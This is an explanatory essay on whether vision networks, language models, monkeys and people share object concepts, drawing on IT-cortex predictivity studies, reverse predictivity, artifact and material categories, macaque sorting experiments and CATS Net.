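Comparisons with brains mostly use recordings from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region late in the visual pathway of monkeys and people that is important for recognising objects. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues popularised a way of testing whether a network's features resemble the activity of neurons there:

1. Show the same pictures to a monkey and to the network, and record the response of each neuron and each unit.
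2. For each neuron, use some of the pictures to find the weighted sum of units that best predicts its response.
3. Predict the neuron's response to the remaining pictures and compare the predictions with the recordings.

The result is usually a share of variance explained:

1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the neuron's average)

Suppose a neuron fires 10, 20, 30 and 40 times for four pictures, and the predictions are 15, 15, 35 and 35. Each error is 5, so the squared errors add up to 100. The squared differences from the average of 25 add up to 500, so the predictions explain 1 − 100/500, or 80%, of the variance.

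Networks trained to classify objects predicted responses in IT cortex better than earlier models of vision. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (2014) also found that the networks separated objects by category as well as the recorded neurons did, despite changes in position, size and background. These results persuaded many researchers that networks and primates recognize objects in similar ways.

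Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, points out that for roughly ten years networks have explained only about half of the variance in responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. He cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre in which networks with more than about 70% accuracy on ImageNet predicted neurons less well than less accurate networks did. If capable networks and brains were converging on one representation, the most capable networks should be the most brain-like.

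### Predicting networks from neurons

A network can predict every neuron well and still contain many features that the brain lacks. Suppose a network has two units, one for overall shape and one for a fine texture, and all the recorded neurons respond only to shape. A weighted sum of the units can predict every neuron perfectly by giving the texture unit a weight of zero. The usual test measures only how well the units predict the neurons, so it would not reveal that the neurons can't predict the texture unit.

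Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, therefore reversed the test, using the responses of macaque IT neurons to predict each unit in a network. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 natural or realistic pictures of things such as bears, chairs and cars, plus 300 drawings, outlines and other altered versions. Networks that explained about half the variance in the neurons' responses often contained many units that the neurons predicted poorly.

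Muzellec and Kar recorded only a small sample of neurons, so the missing information may be elsewhere in IT. To check this, they predicted one monkey's neurons from another's. The predictions worked about equally well in both directions, so the recordings contained enough information to predict another monkey's neurons. This makes it more likely that the unpredictable model units encode something IT doesn't represent, although a larger sample might still predict some of them.

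The units that were poorly predicted from neural activity also seem less relevant to behavior. Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, found that the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting which objects people and macaques could tell apart. Units were also easier to predict in networks trained to resist faint added noise, like the noise that made a network classify a panda as a gibbon. Some of the poorly predicted units may therefore encode fragile pixel patterns that help networks classify photographs but that brains don't use.

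Mineault argues that these results are compatible with networks and brains sharing a core of dimensions. Both findings can be true because methods for finding shared dimensions mainly detect the properties that vary most between pictures, while many of a network's own features each vary only a little and so hardly affect the result. A high alignment score can therefore leave out most of a network's features.

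For this reason, several researchers want stricter comparisons. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes that a model should not only match behaviour but also match a brain's activity as closely as different individuals' brains match one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) compares models with brains using the mappings that align the same brain area in different animals. It reports that a stricter mapping need not reduce how well models predict neurons' responses.

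### Agreement without shared concepts

Even if a network and a person agreed on every similarity judgment, they might not have the same concept of paper, because they can give the same answer for different reasons. A person may pair the sheet of paper with the envelope because people write on both, while a network may do so because both are flat and have straight edges. Among everyday objects, use, material and appearance often go together, so millions of ordinary triplets may include few in which they would lead to different answers. A triplet of a white sheet, a crumpled brown envelope and a white tile would be more informative, because the sheet shares its material and use with the envelope but looks more like the tile.

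Similarities also do not determine where one category ends and another begins. A person and a network could agree on how similar a napkin, a sheet of paper and a cloth are to one another, with the napkin equally similar to the other two, and the person might still count the napkin as paper while the network groups it with cloth. Similarities between whole pictures also cannot show whether a network represents the parts of a sheet as belonging to one object, or represents the sheet as still in the same place when a book covers it.

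Agreement with brain recordings has the same weakness. *Monkey See, Model Knew* (2025) used models trained only on language to predict, from captions of 1,000 photographs, how the visual cortex of four people and six macaques responded to the photographs. The models showed markedly similar patterns of success in both species, even though macaques have no language. A caption and a monkey's neural responses both carry information about what is in the photograph, so one can predict the other whether or not the monkey and the model share any concepts.

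## Categories that appearance does not settle

A photograph of tracing paper can look like a photograph of frosted plastic film or thin, starched cotton. People still treat the three as different kinds of thing. They know that paper is made from pressed plant fibres for writing, printing or wrapping. English also distinguishes the material, "paper", from the object, a "sheet". A network trained on images can learn these facts only where they affect how paper looks or what usually surrounds it.

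### What a thing is for

Psychologists call anything that people make for a purpose an artifact, and they disagree about what the members of an artifact category have in common. Function alone does not determine what counts as paper, for example. People can write on a wall and wrap a present in a scarf, though neither is paper, and a soaked sheet that can't take ink is still paper. In 1992, Malt and Johnson described objects that had the usual function of a familiar artifact but an unusual build, and people often refused to call them by the familiar name.

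Paul Bloom proposed in 1996 that an object's category depends mainly on its maker's intention, so something is a chair if someone succeeded in making it to be a chair. This explains why a broken chair is still a chair and why a tree stump is not, even if hikers sit on it. In 2000, Susan Gelman and Bloom tested the idea with objects such as a newspaper in the shape of a hat. Adults and children as young as three were more likely to call it a hat if they heard that someone had folded it carefully, and more likely to name its material if they heard that it had ended up that way by accident.

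A photograph can't show whether a newspaper was made into a hat on purpose or crushed into that shape by accident, because the difference lies in the object's history. But things made on purpose usually look different from accidents. They have straighter edges and neater folds, and they appear in shops and on people's heads. A network could therefore sort nearly all hats as people do without representing anybody's intentions. It would fail only on cases like the crushed newspaper, which are presumably rare in photographs.

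### Things and stuff

If someone cuts a cup in half, neither half is a cup. A sheet of paper cut in half becomes two smaller sheets, and every scrap is still paper. "Cup" and "sheet" name kinds of object, while "paper" names a kind of substance.

Young children make this distinction when they learn new words. *The emergence of abstract ideas* (Colunga and Smith, 2003) describes experiments from 1991 in which two-year-olds saw an unfamiliar solid object and heard an invented name for it. When asked which of two other things had the same name, the children chose the one with the same shape but a different material. When the named thing was a pile of face cream or sand, they chose the one made of the same material.

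Some psychologists think that children start out with this distinction and use it to learn words. Colunga and Smith argue that children learn it from words, since the youngest ones do not show it and it becomes stronger between about 18 and 36 months. They propose three steps:

1. A child links the word "ball" to particular balls and the word "cup" to particular cups.
2. From these examples, the child learns that balls are round and that cups are cup-shaped.
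3. After many such words, the child generalises across them. Names for solid things go with shape, and names for non-solid things go with material.

Colunga and Smith trained a small network on pairs of words and things to find out whether simple association could produce the third step. Its vocabulary had the same regularities as the first 300 nouns that children learning English typically know, including exceptions such as "soap", which names a solid by its material. Each time the network received "ball", it also received the same pattern for shape and a new random pattern for material. Colunga and Smith then tested it on new shapes and materials. The network represented solid things as more alike if they shared a shape, and non-solid things as more alike if they shared a material.

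The network also did not extend a name from a solid thing to a non-solid one of the same shape. In the children's early vocabulary, only "egg" names both solid and non-solid things. Colunga and Smith therefore predicted that children would not extend names this way either. They taught children of 30 to 36 months that a U-shaped object covered in red sand-paint was a "Teema". The children extended the name to U-shapes made of other solids, but they no longer preferred the matching shape when it was made of a non-solid such as shaving cream.

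This is good evidence that a learner can acquire the distinction from named examples. It is much weaker evidence about learning from pixels, because the network received shape, material and solidity as separate inputs. A vision network would have to work these out from an image. Solidity may not be visible there, whereas the children in the 1991 experiments could touch the cream.

Paper is also an awkward case for the rule, because it is solid but takes its name from its material, as soap does. A learner that applied the rule strictly would extend "paper" to a white tile of the same shape, and would need further examples to correct the mistake. The line between objects and materials may also vary by language. In 1997, Mutsumi Imai and Dedre Gentner compared speakers of English with speakers of Japanese, whose grammar does not separate "two sheets" from "some paper" as English does. Both groups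 extended the names of complicated objects by shape. For solids with very simple shapes, English speakers still went by shape, but Japanese speakers did so much less often. A flat sheet has a very simple shape, so its appearance may not determine whether people think of it mainly as an object or as a material.

### Which rules monkeys can learn

Macaques see much as people do but have no language and know little of human culture, so they can be used to test how well images can be sorted by sight without words. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained three macaques on more than ten sorting rules over about 315,000 trials.

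In each trial, a picture appeared on a touchscreen with two grey boxes, and the monkey dragged the picture to one of them. The picture then reappeared at the correct box, and a correct choice earned juice. The monkey had to infer the rule from this feedback. With about 100 pictures of animate and inanimate things, the monkeys reached roughly 90% accuracy within a week. They did worst on unusual examples, such as a coiled snake and a roast chicken (which counted as inanimate). They also learned to separate natural things from man-made ones, mammals from reptiles and amphibians, and tools from electronics.

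The researchers then tested three of these rules on a much larger scale, using photographs from THINGS, the database behind the odd-one-out judgments. After training on 100 photographs for each rule, the monkeys sorted between 1,500 and 3,600 new ones, each shown only once. They sorted kinds of object absent from training about as well as kinds they had practised with, so they were not simply matching each photograph to one they remembered.

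Several controls make it unlikely that the monkeys relied on a single cue. They could still tell animate from inanimate things in silhouettes and cartoons, and mammals from other animals after the researchers distorted the fur's texture. When Zhang and colleagues assigned kinds of object to the two boxes at random, the monkeys learned more slowly and generalised poorly. The ordinary rules therefore matched some structure that the monkeys could see.

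That structure was enough for the rule about man-made things, even though whether a thing is man-made depends on where it came from. The monkeys also generalised rules for indoor and outdoor scenes and for large and small objects. They had much more trouble with two rules that depend on human knowledge. One separated things related to fire, such as lighters and fire extinguishers, from things related to water, such as taps and bathtubs. The other separated Western objects, such as crowns and Easter eggs, from Eastern ones, such as mooncakes and Chinese knots.

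| Rule | Monkeys, new pictures | Networks trained without text | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, natural or man-made, mammal or other animal | 75–93% | above 90% | almost perfect |
| Fire or water | 46–64% | 53–75% | almost perfect |
| Western or Eastern | about 50% | 46–60% | almost perfect |

A lighter and a fire extinguisher look nothing alike, and they are related to fire in opposite ways. Grouping them requires knowing what they are for. CLIP, which learned from captions, did better than chance on both difficult rules.

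When Zhang and colleagues compared success and failure picture by picture, the monkeys were most like networks trained without text, and people were most like CLIP and a similar network, SigLIP 2. The comparison has weaknesses. People made hardly any mistakes, so any network that did better on the difficult rules would have looked more human, whatever the reason for its success. CLIP had also learned from hundreds of times as many images as the networks trained on ImageNet, so text may not be the only cause of its advantage. Of the networks trained without text, all but DINO had learned from human labels.

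The monkeys' failures may also have more to do with experience than with language. They grew up in a laboratory and had probably never seen a lighter in use. In a commentary on the study, *Visual Categorization* (2026), Wang asks whether monkeys with richer lives would learn the cultural rules.

### What successful sorting leaves open

Zhang and colleagues say their method cannot show whether the monkeys have a concept such as "mammal". They note that psychologists often require a concept to also include knowledge of function or links between the senses. They conclude that many categories are already partly present in the image on the retina, which makes the corresponding concepts easier to form.

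A learner can also follow a different rule from the one the experimenter had in mind. Wang gives the example of a flamingo in one group and a tuna in the other. The rule might be "bird or fish" or "flies or swims", and only testing a new case, such as a penguin, can reveal which one the learner follows. Similarly, a learner being taught the category "paper" might see printer paper in one group and clear plastic film in the other. If it then put tracing paper with the film, it would have learned to sort by transparency.

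One of the study's two reviewers raised the same concern and asked whether monkeys and people apply the same rules. A picture's difficulty for monkeys correlated only moderately with its difficulty for people, at 0.30 to 0.43. The reviewer also found it unclear what made some pictures harder than others, and how far performance during training reflected repeated rewards for the same pictures. The reviewer criticized the link between the monkeys' choices and activity in visual cortex for resting on a small set of recordings from other animals. The other reviewer asked for the networks to be given the control tests as well. The researchers have promised further analyses, including one of whether people are slower on the pictures that monkeys consistently get wrong.

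These concerns cast more doubt on the successes than on the failures. A monkey that sorts animals correctly may be using some other rule, but a monkey that sorts Western and Eastern objects no better than chance has clearly not found a rule that works. Li, Henderson and colleagues (2025) report a similar limit in *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction*, which compared over 200 networks with macaques, children and adults on three matching tasks. As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both the networks and the monkeys moved further from those of adults. Training with language was one of several factors that affected how closely a network matched people.

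### What words supply

Even a meaningless word can change how a child groups things. Colunga and Smith describe how children shown a carrot, a tomato and a rabbit may put the carrot with the rabbit, perhaps because the two often appear together. If an adult calls the carrot "a dax" and asks for another dax, the children choose the tomato, because they have learned that things with the same name are usually the same kind of thing. Children are also more likely to infer what a thing is for when it has a name.

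Language models learn from far more words than any child hears. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the odd-one-out task to language models and to multimodal models, which also process images. They reduced the models' 4.7 million judgments about the objects in THINGS to 66 dimensions, as earlier researchers had done with people's answers. The dimensions were stable and mostly easy to interpret, and they grouped objects by meaning much as people do. They also matched activity in regions of the human brain that respond to bodies, faces and places. According to Xinhua (2025), the multimodal models agreed with people's choices more consistently than the language-only models did.

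*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion from similar evidence, that human-like concepts can arise from predicting text, without any contact with the world. But people wrote the text, and sentences about paper mention pens, envelopes and printers because people already group these things together. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) found that language models arrange concepts much like Wikidata, a database of facts compiled by volunteers, and suggests that the models absorb this shared knowledge from raw text. As with captions, this evidence cannot show that a system would find those categories by itself.

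Researchers also disagree about how stable these concepts are. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* (2023) argues that people's concepts of concrete things have a core that changes little from task to task, because it comes from the senses and from action. In the language models of that time, a word's representation depended on the words around it, so it was unclear whether the word had any meaning of its own. The 2025 paper reports that representations in newer models converge on a structure that does not depend on context. If that holds up, a stable core does not require a body, though such a core could still leave out much of what people know.

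### What text leaves out

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts of human concepts language models lack. The researchers asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on the same scales that thousands of people had used. Seven scales, such as how exciting a thing is or how easy it is to picture, were not directly tied to a particular sense or movement. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five concerned actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

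The researchers then compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well individual people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

| Model | Training data | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
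| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models agreed with people least about actions. For example, a model might learn from text that a blank sheet of paper is dull and easy to picture, but learn less accurately how much people use their hands with it. Xu and colleagues also found that models trained on images agreed better with people on scales related to vision. This comparison does not isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways. By the count in the table, Gemini did no better on the senses than the models trained on text alone.

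These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Rating scales can also overstate a language model's abilities, because the property to consider is given in the question. Recent models give fairly human-like ratings for sensory and social properties, but when they produce words freely, they do not use these properties the way people do.

Therefore, neither text nor photographs provide the stiffness of card or the feel of a fold, although both contain traces left by people who have felt them.

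### Passing a category between networks

People can also teach each other categories through words. A person who has never seen papyrus can learn to recognise it from a description. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CATS Net, a system that does something similar with short codes instead of words.

Each category in CATS Net has a code of 20 numbers. To answer whether a picture shows paper, the system works as follows:

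1. An ordinary image network, already trained on ImageNet's labels, turns the picture into 2,048 numbers.
2. One module turns the code for paper into a list of multipliers between 0 and 1.
3. A second module multiplies the picture's numbers by these, so that the code determines which ones count. It does the same at two later layers, then answers yes or no.

Suppose the picture gives the numbers (2, 1, 4). If the multipliers for paper are (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), the result is (1.8, 0.1, 2.0). If the multipliers for cup are (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the result is (0.2, 0.8, 0.8). Training alternates between adjusting the two modules and adjusting the codes. On new pictures from ImageNet's 1,000 categories, accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% across categories, compared with 50% for guessing.

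To test communication, Guo and colleagues trained a "teacher" network on all 100 categories of a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, and a "student" network on 99 of them. Another network learned to translate the teacher's codes into the student's using only the 99 shared categories, then translated the teacher's code for the missing category, such as apple. The researchers repeated the experiment 100 times, leaving out a different category each time. With the translated code and no further training, the student answered correctly 73% of the time on average.

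Codes taken from text worked about as well. Guo and colleagues trained CATS Net on 99 categories, using fixed codes based on how often each category's name appeared near other words. When given the code for the remaining category, the network recognised pictures of it with 75% accuracy. The way people use the word "apple" therefore contains enough information to pick out many pictures of apples, provided that the network has already learned how words and pictures correspond for other things.

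Guo and colleagues contrast CATS Net with multimodal language models, which rely on existing words, and present it as forming concepts from sensory experience. But its image network had learned from ImageNet's human labels, and the yes-or-no answers used to train CATS Net came from the labels of ImageNet or CIFAR-100. People had therefore decided before training began that there should be a code for apples. The student's image network had probably also learned to recognise at least one variety of apple already, because ImageNet's labels include Granny Smiths. The experiments show that a short code can carry a category from one network to another, but not that CATS Net would have formed the category without those labels.

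### Traces of use and material in images

Photographs contain clues to material. In 2015, Sean Bell and colleagues trained networks on about three million image patches that people had labelled with 23 materials, including paper, plastic and fabric. The best network reached 85% accuracy. Because the training labels named the materials, this does not show that a network would separate paper from plastic without such labels.

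CATS Net provides a weaker hint. Guo and colleagues compared its 20-number codes with dimensions derived from people's odd-one-out choices, including one they call "metal/tool". For each of 30 trained versions, they used the number that best matched this dimension. The average correlation was 0.27, and all 30 versions passed the threshold of 0.107. That threshold is too low for the best of 20 numbers, since about 40% of versions would pass by chance if the numbers were independent. Chance is still a poor explanation for all 30 passing. But a correlation of 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation, and the dimension mixes a material with a use. A network that recognised hammers and spanners by shape would score well on it without representing metal.

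The rule about fire and water is the most direct test here of whether networks represent what objects are used for, and networks trained without text did poorly on it. Muttenthaler and colleagues' difficulty in recovering sports equipment from image embeddings also suggests a weakness with use. The monkeys' success with tools and electronics is consistent with this, because a screen or a row of buttons is visible. Networks seem to represent use when it affects appearance, but not when objects with the same use look different. Training on video might partly close this gap, since ink visibly soaks into paper but beads on plastic film.
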